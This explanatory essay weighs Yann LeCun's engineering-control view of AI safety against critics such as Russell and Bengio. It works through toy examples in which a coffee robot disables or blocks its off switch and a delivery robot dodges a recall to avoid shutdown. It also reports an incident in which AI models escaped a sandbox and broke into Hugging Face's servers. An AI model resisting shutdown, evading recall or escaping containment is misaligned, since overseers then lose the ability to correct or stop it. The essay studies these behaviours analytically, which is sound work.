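# Strategic AI behaviour that the designed objective does not cover, and whether engineering control underestimates it

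## What is engineering control of an AI, and what do its critics say it misses?

Engineering control is the position that people can keep advanced artificial intelligence safe by the methods that made aircraft safe. Designers give the system a good objective, add safeguards, contain it, and fix what goes wrong. Its most prominent defender is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who now chairs the company AMI Labs and who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. Its critics include Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that a capable system may find strategies its designers never wrote into the objective, such as resisting shutdown, deceiving testers, or exploiting something the objective leaves out.

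Supporters of engineering control and its critics disagree about whether the ordinary cycle of design, test and repair still works when the machine being tested can plan. Neither side claims that AI is harmless or that making it safe takes no effort.

### Objectives, planners and training

The makers of a delivery robot might want parcels to arrive quickly. They have to express that goal as an *objective function*, a formula that gives each outcome a number. For example, the robot could earn 20 points for delivering a parcel and lose 1 point for every minute the trip takes. Engineers call this kind of score a *reward*, which the system is designed to maximize. They could also flip the sign and call it a *cost*, which the system would be designed to minimize.

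The robot also needs a way to turn the formula into movement, and one way is planning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun explains that a *world model* takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows. A *planner* then searches possible sequences of actions for the one with the best predicted score. Suppose the road to a customer takes 12 minutes and a short cut through a neighbour's flower bed takes 8. The road scores 20 − 12 = 8 points and the flower bed scores 20 − 8 = 12, so the robot drives through the flowers. The planner has worked correctly, but the formula has no term for flowers because its designers didn't think of them. This difference between the objective as written and what its designers want is the *specification gap*.

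The other way is training. Engineers let the robot make thousands of trips, score each one, and adjust its internal parameters to make what it did on the high-scoring trips more likely. The hard part is deciding which of the many steps on a good trip deserve the credit. LeCun describes reinforcement learning, the best-known method of this kind, as a way of passing the final result back to the individual moves. Chatbot makers do something similar but simpler. They ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers people liked.

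A planner evaluates the formula for its objective every time it acts, while a trained system may contain no copy of the formula, only dispositions that happened to score well on it. An engineer who corrects a planner's objective therefore changes what it does next, but after correcting a training objective, the engineer has to train the system again and check what it learned. Some systems combine the two methods by having a trained model propose many candidate answers and a second one pick the best. LeCun regards this as a primitive form of search.

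### The engineering position

LeCun first claims that designers decide what a machine pursues and can therefore build safety in from the start. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasts them with large language models, which developers make safe afterwards by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a 2025 session, reports that he also predicted AI with an explicit objective and built-in guardrails. His own architecture develops this idea in detail, with a planner that minimises a partly hand-written cost function.

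He also claims that the remaining faults can be fixed. The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that safety will come through "a process of iterative refinement", as it did with cars and airplanes. He doesn't claim this will be easy, and he accepts that slightly wrong designs may hurt some people, as cars and airplanes have, but he denies that they will wipe out humanity.

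Engineering control also includes containment, often in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that is supposed to keep a program away from everything outside it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models got out of a sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reports LeCun's lack of concern about extinction. He blames this year's rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin's (2026) account of his Fortune interview in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, similarly treats such behaviour as evidence about the developer's testing and safeguards, and rejects talk of "an emergent will by the software", in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data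 breach ‘deeply concerning’*. But she concludes that companies have underinvested in containment and need enforceable duties, a much less relaxed view than LeCun's.

At an event in Seoul on October 12, 2026, LeCun also said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and dominate humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He told Manyika that AI systems will work like a staff of research assistants, some of them better than us at particular problems, and that "we will still be their boss".

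None of this requires him to believe that today's language models are safe. According to the forum post, he agrees with many safety researchers that models which generate text piece by piece are uncontrollable, but he thinks they are too weak to be a threat. In Seoul he said that fine-tuning can keep them from giving dangerous answers. He seems to think that such fixes are good enough for weak systems but that strong ones will need a different design, which would make these remarks consistent.

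### The critique

The critics don't all argue alike, but most of their arguments rely on some version of these four premises:

1. A capable system searches widely for ways to score well, and finds some that its designers did not think of.
2. Some of those ways are strategic: they work through their effect on other agents or on the system's own future options.
3. Designers cannot list all such ways in advance, so the terms and constraints they write will miss some.
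4. Tests and repairs may come too late, either because the system behaves well only while people are testing it or because the first serious failure does damage that nobody can undo.

The two sides mostly agree on Premise 1. LeCun himself treats search as the core of intelligent inference, with one component that looks for solutions and another that checks them, and he complains that language models do too little search. He values planning because it can handle situations nobody has met before, and a system that can do that will also produce plans its designers have never seen.

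For premise 2, suppose that a dispatcher recalls robots by radio for inspection at noon, and that a recall delays the robot by 30 minutes. A planner with a crude world model cannot take this into account. A planner whose model is good enough to predict the dispatcher can find that a detour through an underpass with no radio signal adds 3 minutes but avoids the 30-minute delay, a gain of 27 points. Unlike the short cut through the flower bed, this detour is strategic, because it raises the score only through its effect on what the dispatcher can do.

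The designers can respond to each discovery. A penalty of 5 points for crossing a flower bed lowers that route from 12 points to 7, below the road's 8, and the robot goes back to the road. But according to premise 3, they can't finish the list beforehand. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who made the argument early, compares the attempt to whacking moles: "There are a million ways to get around constraints", he says in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture. An engineer can fairly answer that nobody finished the list for jet engines beforehand either. In the robot's case, the first failure damaged some flowers, and then the makers fixed the formula.

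The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4. Someone who accepts the first three premises and rejects the fourth still holds the engineering position, since every earlier technology surprised its designers too. Bengio addresses this premise in his response to the Hugging Face break-in, saying he wants action to prevent such cases "rather than attempting to clean up the damage after the fact". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, is calmer about the break-in but still complains that developers meet problems with "afterthought, rather than forethought". Both warn about where late repair could lead, but they don't show that it failed in this case, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion and OpenAI traced it to its own models within days of Hugging Face's report.

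### Three routes to a strategy nobody planned

A strategy that the designers never specified can arise in different ways, and people on both sides of the debate often fail to distinguish between them.

In the first route, the system pursues its objective correctly, and the objective makes some subgoal useful. A delivery robot can't deliver anything if its battery is flat or someone has switched it off, so staying charged and staying in operation help with deliveries. They would help a lawn-mowing robot just as much. An *instrumental subgoal* is something a system pursues only because it helps reach another goal, and *instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different final goals give reason for the same subgoals. Many of these subgoals are welcome, since a robot that recharges itself is a better product, but the one in the underpass example is not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*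 (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that resources or continued operation could acquire instrumental value, depending on the system and its constraints, but that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

In the second route, the objective leaves something out and the system exploits the omission. The flower bed is a mild case. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute described a real one. They rewarded a learning program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The program did not deceive anyone, and plenty of reward hacking is no more strategic than that. It becomes strategic when the score depends on what people do. If the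 robot's makers deduct points for complaints, the robot can score as well by keeping customers from complaining as by giving them no reason to complain.

In the third route, training produces a goal other than the stated one. Imagine that every customer in the training town had a yellow front door. A robot that learned "go to the address on the parcel" and a robot that learned "go to the nearest yellow door on this street" might earn identical scores for months. In the next town, the second robot drives efficiently to the wrong houses. This is *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from the ordinary incompetence LeCun describes when he complains that a language model suddenly looks stupid because a question falls outside its training. In that case the model's ability fails, whereas the yellow-door robot keeps its ability and applies it to the wrong goal.

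These problems should be kept apart because they need different repairs. A missing penalty for flower beds is easy to add once someone notices it. Adding such a penalty doesn't help with the yellow doors, because the right goal and the wrong one would still earn the same points on every training trip. At the underpass, the robot has an incentive to avoid the recall because it loses a point for every minute, a penalty its makers included deliberately so that parcels would arrive quickly. The underpass could also be described as an omission, since the formula has no term for answering recalls, and an engineer would naturally try adding one. But it is harder to tell whether a good planner would find a way around that term than whether it would find a way around a flower-bed penalty.

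### What "emergent" means

In this debate, a strategy is *emergent* if nobody explicitly designed it. A chess program's queen sacrifice is emergent because the programmers wrote the rules and the search procedure, and the search produced the sacrifice.

The word "emergent" does not imply consciousness. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise think the gravest scenarios require neither consciousness nor hostility. Nor does the word imply that software has a will of its own, a claim Dignum rejects. Marcus says that in the Hugging Face case the system built no goal for itself and was just trying to cheat on a test. He may well be right, but the means could still be emergent, because in the first two routes people supply the goal and the system supplies only the way of reaching it.

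It also does not imply a sudden jump. The underpass detour might turn up on one trip in a thousand at first, then become common as the world model improves. Such strategies could exist even if LeCun is right that progress is gradual, though gradual progress would affect whether somebody notices them in time.

An unexpected strategy need not be harmful, either. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy published a program that learned to play Nintendo games, and when it was about to lose at Tetris it paused the game indefinitely, which harmed no one. Designers often want unexpected solutions. LeCun hopes to use world models to find chemical compounds with properties that chemists specify, and a planner that found only the compounds its designers already had in mind would be of little use. So the critics have to show that some unexpected strategies are dangerous and that testing would miss them, not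 just that many occur.

### Where the idea came from

Omohundro (2007) set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. In his ten-minute talk on the paper that March, he chose a chess robot as his example because it sounds harmless, and claimed that without careful design it would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and take resources. He meant this to apply to neural networks, theorem provers and any other design that seeks goals. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for engineers to counteract them. He had expected people to agree and start work on safe designs, but some listeners stood up red in the face and screamed, as Omohundro (2016) recalls in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

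The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name. His 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, credits Omohundro and argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive", since people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without feeling any urge to. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to many more readers, and philosophers have continued to debate it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what promoting a goal means. Russell had earlier illustrated the point with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* objects to what he calls the standard model of building AI, in which people specify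 a fixed objective and the machine optimises it, and proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want. LeCun, by contrast, relies on a fixed objective that engineers write in advance to make his design safe.

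## How would a designed cost keep an AI safe?

The strongest version of engineering control makes safety part of how the machine chooses its actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed a machine that acts by searching for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Engineers write part of that cost by hand, and the machine's learning cannot change that part. LeCun presented the design as a position paper, not a finished technology, and said that almost all of its ideas came from other people. His contribution was mainly to combine them into one system, which he has since called objective-driven AI.

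### The parts of the machine

*Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary published four months before the paper by Meta AI, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, lists six modules. Perception estimates the present state of the world from sensor signals. The world model also fills in what the sensors missed. It predicts abstract descriptions instead of pixels, because a driver, for example, has to anticipate other cars but not the position of each leaf on roadside trees. LeCun's method for learning such descriptions is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. The actor serves as the planner. A short-term memory records states and their costs.

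The cost module turns each state into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and explains as discomfort. One part of the module, the *intrinsic cost*, is fixed. For a robot, it might include terms for heavy impacts, dangerous heat and a low battery. It might also include a drive to stand up and walk, and social drives such as finding people's pain unpleasant. Meta AI's summary also mentions violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints.

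The other part, the *critic*, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A battery at 30 per cent may add no intrinsic cost now, but the critic can learn that the battery often runs out later. It takes an old state from memory, compares its prediction for that state with the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference. If it predicted 4 and the later cost was 7, the squared difference is 3² = 9.

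The sixth module, the configurator, prepares the others for each task. It picks subgoals and sets how much each part of the cost counts. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of his proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

### The formula and one planning cycle

For a single state s, the cost is a weighted sum of intrinsic terms (IC) plus a weighted sum of trained terms (TC):

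C(s) = [u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)] + [v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)]

The u's and v's are the weights. The total cost of a plan adds up the costs of all the states that the world model predicts, from the first to the last:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a crowded pavement to reach a customer's door. Each minute costs 1 point. The designers have also added a guardrail term that equals 1 in any state where the robot hits a person and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 10. To keep things simple, the critic contributes nothing and the world model predicts one state per minute. LeCun's planning cycle then has seven steps:

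1. **Perception.** The robot estimates the present state: it is at the kerb with a parcel, and people are walking past.
2. **Proposal.** The actor proposes driving straight ahead. Call this plan A.
3. **Simulation.** The world model predicts that the robot will be among the pedestrians after one minute and will reach the door after two, hitting someone in the second minute.
4. **Evaluation.** The first predicted state costs 1 and the second costs 1 + 10 = 11, so plan A costs 12.
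5. **Planning.** The actor looks for something cheaper and finds plan B, which waits for a gap and reaches the door after five minutes without touching anyone. It costs 5.
6. **Acting.** The robot carries out only the beginning of plan B, by waiting for a minute, and then starts the cycle again from a fresh look at the pavement.
7. **Memory.** It stores the states and costs, and the critic can later learn from them.

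Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. Its great advantage comes from step 6, where the robot looks again after every action and can correct a prediction that has started to go wrong. In step 5, the actor can often calculate which small changes to its actions would lower the cost. Where the cost jumps, as when a near miss becomes a collision, the actor may need another kind of search.

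Longer tasks need several levels of planning. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a Harvard lecture, uses the example of a trip from New York University to Paris. The top level plans to reach the airport. That becomes the goal of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. LeCun wants guardrails at every level, which should catch a dangerous taxi ride even when the overall itinerary looks harmless.

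### Soft penalties and hard constraints

The robot waited because the guardrail weight, w, was high enough. Plan A has a task cost of 2 and one violation, so its total is 2 + w. Plan B has a task cost of 5 and no violation, so its total is 5. The planner therefore chooses B only if w is more than 3. If w were 2, plan A's total would be 4, and the robot would drive into somebody to save three minutes because that plan has the lower total.

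This is a *soft penalty*, so the planner still commits a violation whenever the saving is larger than the penalty. A weight of 10 is enough here, but if roadworks stretched the patient route to 50 minutes, w would have to exceed 48.

Uncertainty lowers the penalty for violations further. Suppose the world model gives plan A a one in ten chance of hitting someone. A planner that minimises the average cost scores A at 2 + 0.1w, and chooses B only if w exceeds 30. LeCun's slides also allow for planning against the worst case, which would treat the collision as certain and bring the threshold back to 3. But even waiting on a crowded pavement carries a small risk. If both plans could end in a collision, worst-case planning adds w to both, and the planner again chooses the faster one.

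With a *hard constraint*, by contrast, the planner discards every plan with a predicted violation and picks the remaining plan with the lowest designed cost. It rejects Plan A however much time that plan would save. Sometimes no plan remains. If a cyclist falls in front of the robot and every option, including braking, involves some contact, a hard constraint doesn't identify the least bad option, whereas a soft penalty does. And because no plan has exactly zero risk, the designers must decide how much risk counts as a violation. If they choose one in 10,000, the planner can take any amount of risk below that limit.

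The guardrails in LeCun's formula are soft constraints, because they are weighted terms in a sum. But he also says in his slides that such systems "must satisfy objectives" and that guardrails can make them "safe by construction", which sounds more like a hard constraint. A designer could use both, with hard constraints for injuries and soft penalties for lateness and trampled flowers. This would strengthen LeCun's case, because an urgent enough delivery could no longer outweigh an injury.

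### Why the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed

A well-chosen weight must also stay fixed. LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed to learning and to outside modification, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". A system that could retrain its own cost could easily minimise it by setting every term to zero. The robot would then score equally well whether it delivered parcels, stood still or ran people over. A fixed intrinsic cost also gives the critic a stable target, so the costs that follow can keep correcting its wrong predictions.

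However, only the cost terms are immutable, and the configurator can still change their weights. LeCun suggests letting it change only the weights, because more complex adjustments could make the basic drives, including the safety guardrails, hard to control. But if the configurator lowered w from 10 to 2 for an urgent delivery, the robot would go into the crowd even with every guardrail term intact. The designers would have to make the guardrail weights immutable as well.

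They would also have to watch the critic, whose output goes into the same sum. If it wrongly predicted that plan A would save 8 points later, A's total would fall to w − 6, and w would have to exceed 11 instead of 3.

A cost that nobody can modify also conflicts somewhat with a safety strategy of fixing what goes wrong. Presumably LeCun means that nobody should be able to change a machine's cost while it is operating, but engineers can still give the next version a better one. That would work for a fleet of delivery robots, as long as the robots return to the workshop to be updated.

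### Why LeCun thinks this is safer than a language model

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Fine-tuning makes harmful answers less likely, but it doesn't add a step at which the model has to check its answer against a rule. LeCun argues in his slides that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1 per cent, that gives about 37 per cent for 100 tokens and less than 1 per cent for 500. He concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

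The calculation assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong and that the model never recovers from an error. A model that checks and revises its draft violates the second assumption, so the formula doesn't show that long answers must fail.

His better argument is that an objective-driven system can act only by minimising its cost, so it cannot depart from its guardrails. Fine-tuning gives a language model something like a tendency to refuse, which a clever prompt may get around. Someone who gives a planner a harmful task changes only the task term, and the guardrail terms still add to the cost of every harmful plan. Those terms also apply to the whole predicted course of events, so they add to the cost of a plan that reaches a harmless final state by way of a terrible one.

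This gives engineers a good reply to critics who say nobody can list every dangerous strategy in advance, because engineers don't need to list them. A term that counts collisions penalises plan A, and it would also penalise a plan that no designer had imagined, provided that the world model predicts the collision. LeCun similarly argues that unexpected conditions can defeat behaviour that engineers programmed step by step, whereas a system with an objective can look for another way to satisfy it. The designers still have to describe the harmful outcomes, but there are far fewer of these than ways of causing them.

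LeCun's design includes an exception to the claim that the system can act only by minimising its cost. Full planning is slow, and because the system has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a policy module that learns to imitate the planner's choices. In Mode-1, the system uses this module to go straight from the perceived state to an action, without using the world model or the cost. In Mode-2, it runs the whole planning cycle. He compares the two modes to the fast and slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in people.

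After enough crossings, then, the robot would wait for a gap without running the planner. In Mode-1 it is a trained system, like a language model, and it avoids collisions only as well as it has learned to imitate the planner. Engineers could reserve Mode-1 for familiar situations, but the robot would then need a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar ones.

LeCun would also write obedience into the cost. In 2025 he proposed "submission to humans" and empathy as built-in drives. Empathy was already in the 2022 paper, which describes a possible term that lowers the cost when the robot perceives joy in people nearby. In the 2024 slides he says that engineers will make these systems subservient to humans, and that people who fear a robot takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He thinks a machine would try to dominate only if it had a drive to do so, and that no sensible engineer would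 give it one.

These two drives can conflict. Suppose the robot's owner orders it to push through the crowd. If disobedience adds 8 points to a plan's cost and w is 10, plan B's cost rises to 13 while plan A's stays at 12, so the robot obeys and hits someone. The designers have to decide in advance how to weigh obedience against injuries, or rule out injuries with a hard constraint.

LeCun doesn't think this kind of problem is new. He says law making has given us long experience of designing objectives for "human and superhuman entities". He expects to get the terms right through trial and error and tests in sandboxed systems. The comparison with law is fair, but it also shows the weakness of soft penalties, since a company can decide that a fine is cheaper than obeying the law.

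Guardrails also don't restrain someone who builds an AI without them. LeCun wants AI platforms to be open source, with shared guardrail objectives, and he expects the good side's "AI police" to take down malicious systems. The machine's own learning can't change an immutable cost, but a person who has the code can delete part of it.

### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to build systems based on world models. His company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), launched in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that it raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The company aims to build "controllable and safe" systems that understand the world, remember, reason and plan, according to a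 statement quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

The results reported so far are about understanding the world. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, AMI had neither a product nor a research result of its own at the time of the funding round. The closest it had was VL-JEPA, a model for images and text that LeCun and some of the engineers who joined AMI had published in December 2025. With 1.6 billion parameters, it reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at visual understanding and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. According to the article, matching those models was not a feat in itself.

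Later work is more ambitious, but its results are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the target of JEPA training but also showed that current models remain brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) reports that on October 29 LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study claiming that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If that holds up, it strengthens the safety case, because guardrails depend on good predictions, but it doesn't show whether a planner will respect its guardrails.

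A real test of that may be years away. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that LeCun has indicated AMI may not have a product for about five years. It ranked AMI last among comparable start-ups, though its reviewer admits this may be because he believes in language models and LeCun doesn't.

The delay matters because the safety case covers only machines built to this design. If language models remain the most capable systems in the meantime, a future planner's guardrails won't make them safer. LeCun's answer is that language models are too limited to endanger humanity. He repeated this view at Sciences Po in September, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026).

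### What the argument assumes

Even if AMI succeeds in building the whole machine, the machine's safety would depend on an accurate world model, because the guardrails score predicted states, not real ones. If the world model wrongly predicts that the pedestrians will step aside, plan A shows no violation and costs 2. Raising w doesn't help, since w × 0 is 0 whether w is 10 or a million, and a hard constraint would also allow the plan. Looking again after each action helps if the mistake becomes visible gradually, but not if the first action does the damage. LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems to solve in his slides, along with "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space".

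He expects much of the accuracy to come from video. At a Paris conference in July, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He estimated in his 2024 slides that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times more data than a large language model. But a delivery robot also has to predict people. Accuracy about people lets it foresee a collision, and it also let the robot in the underpass foresee the dispatcher's recall.

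The argument also assumes that the guardrail terms recognise harm. Some can do so easily, since a force sensor registers a heavy impact. But no sensor measures whether a person is in pain or whether the robot has obeyed an order as its owner intended. Engineers write the formula for such a term, but its inputs come from the learned perception module and world model. If further training changes how those modules represent a person in pain, the same formula may begin to measure something else. LeCun lists learning cost modules from observed behaviour as another open problem. Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the intrinsic cost is the least finished part of the design.

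Finally, the planner must not find loopholes, even though its job is to find the lowest cost it can. Suppose that the world model fails to predict the harm in one out of every 1,000 harmful plans. An engineer who checked a few dozen of them would probably find no mistakes. A planner that compared 100,000 quick but harmful plans would find about 100 that looked harmless, and it would rank these at the top because they are quick and carry no penalty. The cost terms can also have gaps even when every prediction is right. For example, a submission term that adds 50 points for disobeying a recall adds nothing for entering the underpass, because a robot that never receives the recall hasn't disobeyed it.

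## Can a harmless goal give an AI reason to resist being switched off?

The delivery robot entered the underpass because a recall would have delayed its parcel. Russell argues that almost any fixed goal, even one as harmless as fetching coffee, gives a capable machine a similar reason to avoid interference. He and LeCun debated this claim publicly in 2019, and part of their disagreement can be checked with simple arithmetic.

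In September of that year, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

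### The coffee robot

Russell described his robot as a toy *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected reward.

In Russell's example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. There is some probability, "however small", that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell says that under the optimal policy, the robot necessarily presses the button. It does so because it can't deliver coffee once it is switched off. Russell gave it no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

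A numerical example shows when this is true. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and takes n = 10 steps to fetch. At each step, somebody switches the robot off with probability p = 0.01, and it then scores 0. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the delivery by a discount factor g = 0.99. To make the example milder than Russell's, suppose the button disables the off switch but does nothing to the person. Pressing it takes one extra step, during which nobody can use the switch.

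If the robot leaves the switch alone, it has to get through ten steps of delay and ten steps of risk. Its expected score is:

[g(1 − p)]ⁿ = (0.99 × 0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 0.818

If it disables the switch first, it faces eleven steps of delay and no risk:

gⁿ⁺¹ = 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895

Dividing both expressions by gⁿ shows that disabling the switch pays whenever:

g > (1 − p)ⁿ

The right-hand side is the probability that nobody would have switched the robot off during the task, about 0.904 here. Since 0.99 is larger, the optimal policy disables the switch.

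So Russell is right about this robot, but changing the numbers can change the result:

| Case | Leave the switch alone | Disable it first |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.818 | 0.895 |
| Delay matters more (g = 0.90) | 0.315 | 0.314 |
| Switch-off is very unlikely (p = 0.0005) | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Switch-off is likelier (p = 0.05) | 0.541 | 0.895 |
| The task is longer (n = 100) | 0.134 | 0.362 |

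In the second and third cases, the delay from disabling the switch outweighs the reduction in risk. With g at 0.99, disabling it is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.001. "However small" therefore holds only if disabling the switch has almost no downside. Russell mentions no downside to pressing the button, so he presumably meant that there was none.

The last two cases are more worrying. People are more likely to use the switch when they notice that something is wrong, which is also when the robot gains most by disabling it. The robot also gains more by disabling the switch during a longer task, because people have more chances to use it.

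### A penalty for pressing the button

LeCun replied that engineers can easily avoid this behaviour by adding simple terms to the objective. He compared Russell's argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but he thought nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

He is right about the original example. The robot gains about 0.077 by disabling the switch, so a penalty of 0.078 or more for pressing the button would make it leave the switch alone. For instance, a penalty of 0.08 lowers the score for disabling the switch from 0.895 to 0.815, which is below the 0.818 for leaving it alone.

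The designers should choose a much larger penalty. If p rises to 0.05, the robot gains about 0.35 by pressing the button, so a penalty of 0.08 no longer stops it. A penalty above 1 would always be enough, because this robot can never gain more than 1 point by protecting a single delivery.

However, the penalty applies only to the button. Suppose the off switch is on the robot's back, and the robot can lock the kitchen door behind it so that nobody can reach the switch. If locking the door takes one step, the robot scores 0.895 and incurs no penalty. The planner therefore avoids shutdown in a way that the designers have not ruled out.

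This is Russell's worry about gaps in the objective. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many caveats to write each one into the objective, and that companies have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Francesca Rossi, who was more optimistic, wanted to give such machines priorities so that they understand that coffee isn't worth a human life, but she said this was still a research challenge. An engineer could instead penalise every state in which nobody can reach the switch, however the robot brought it about. That would deal with the door, but showing that such terms cover everything that matters is much harder.

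### Other replies from LeCun and Zador

LeCun first replied that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can then turn it off. The arithmetic supports this, because with only one step to go the robot scores the same whether or not it disables the switch, and after the delivery it loses nothing by being switched off. But people mostly need an off switch while a machine is working, and a robot that disabled its switch at the start has no reason to repair it at the end. Some tasks also have no end. Elliot Olds, who raised the issue in the thread, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

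The Scientific American article mainly argues that intelligence provides the means to a goal, not the goal itself. Animals evolved survival instincts through natural selection, and AI systems did not. LeCun and Zador add that dominance-seeking seems to be more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence. Even if all of this is true, the coffee robot would still disable its switch, because its reason for doing so has nothing to do with instinct. Bostrom shares the article's premise, since he also holds that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The article's argument is a good reply to people who expect machines to develop a desire for power on their own, but Russell doesn't expect that.

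LeCun also said that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, and asked why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate if that is wrong. In the coffee example, a subgoal has as much force as the difference it makes to the final goal. That difference was 0.077 in the original case, where a small built-in penalty outweighed it, as LeCun would expect, but it was 0.35 when switch-off became more likely. Instrumental subgoals can be strong in people too. People mostly want money for what it buys, but they may work for it for forty years. Orangutans may have little to gain from dominating each other, and the article says that competing males occasionally fight over females.

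Zador questioned whether killing would ever be the best plan. He argued that people may retaliate if the robot isn't all-powerful, and that an all-powerful robot has many other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He concluded that the set of scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal is probably "close to a set of measure 0", or almost none.

Zador has a point about retaliation. If attacking the person works but carries a 10 per cent chance that other people destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, the robot's expected score falls to 0.9 × 0.895, or about 0.806, which is less than the 0.818 it gets by doing nothing. But locking the door may carry no such risk, and the force field serves the same purpose as a locked door. Russell answered that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. The risk of retaliation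 therefore makes murder an unlikely strategy, but it doesn't make shutdown resistance any less likely.

LeCun added that physical attacks can stop even a very intelligent machine, and that a specialised defensive AI would beat it. Even if he is right about who would win a conflict, the machine would still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Can people correct the objective later?

LeCun wanted a mechanism for changing objectives quickly when problems appear, and gave Facebook as an example. The company had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought the example supported his side, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since bad side effects had emerged and the company had acted to correct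 them.

By the end of the thread, LeCun listed points on which he thought they agreed. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought the remaining disagreement might be about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

The coffee robot shows how such a system could arise even if its designers did provide a way to modify it. Suppose the switch changes the robot's objective from fetching coffee to fetching tea, instead of turning the robot off. A robot that chooses its actions by their predicted effect on coffee still scores 0 if someone uses the switch. The other numbers don't change either, so the robot again has reason to disable the switch. Repairs therefore work only if the machine can't interfere with them or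 has no reason to, and the designers have to arrange this before the first repair.

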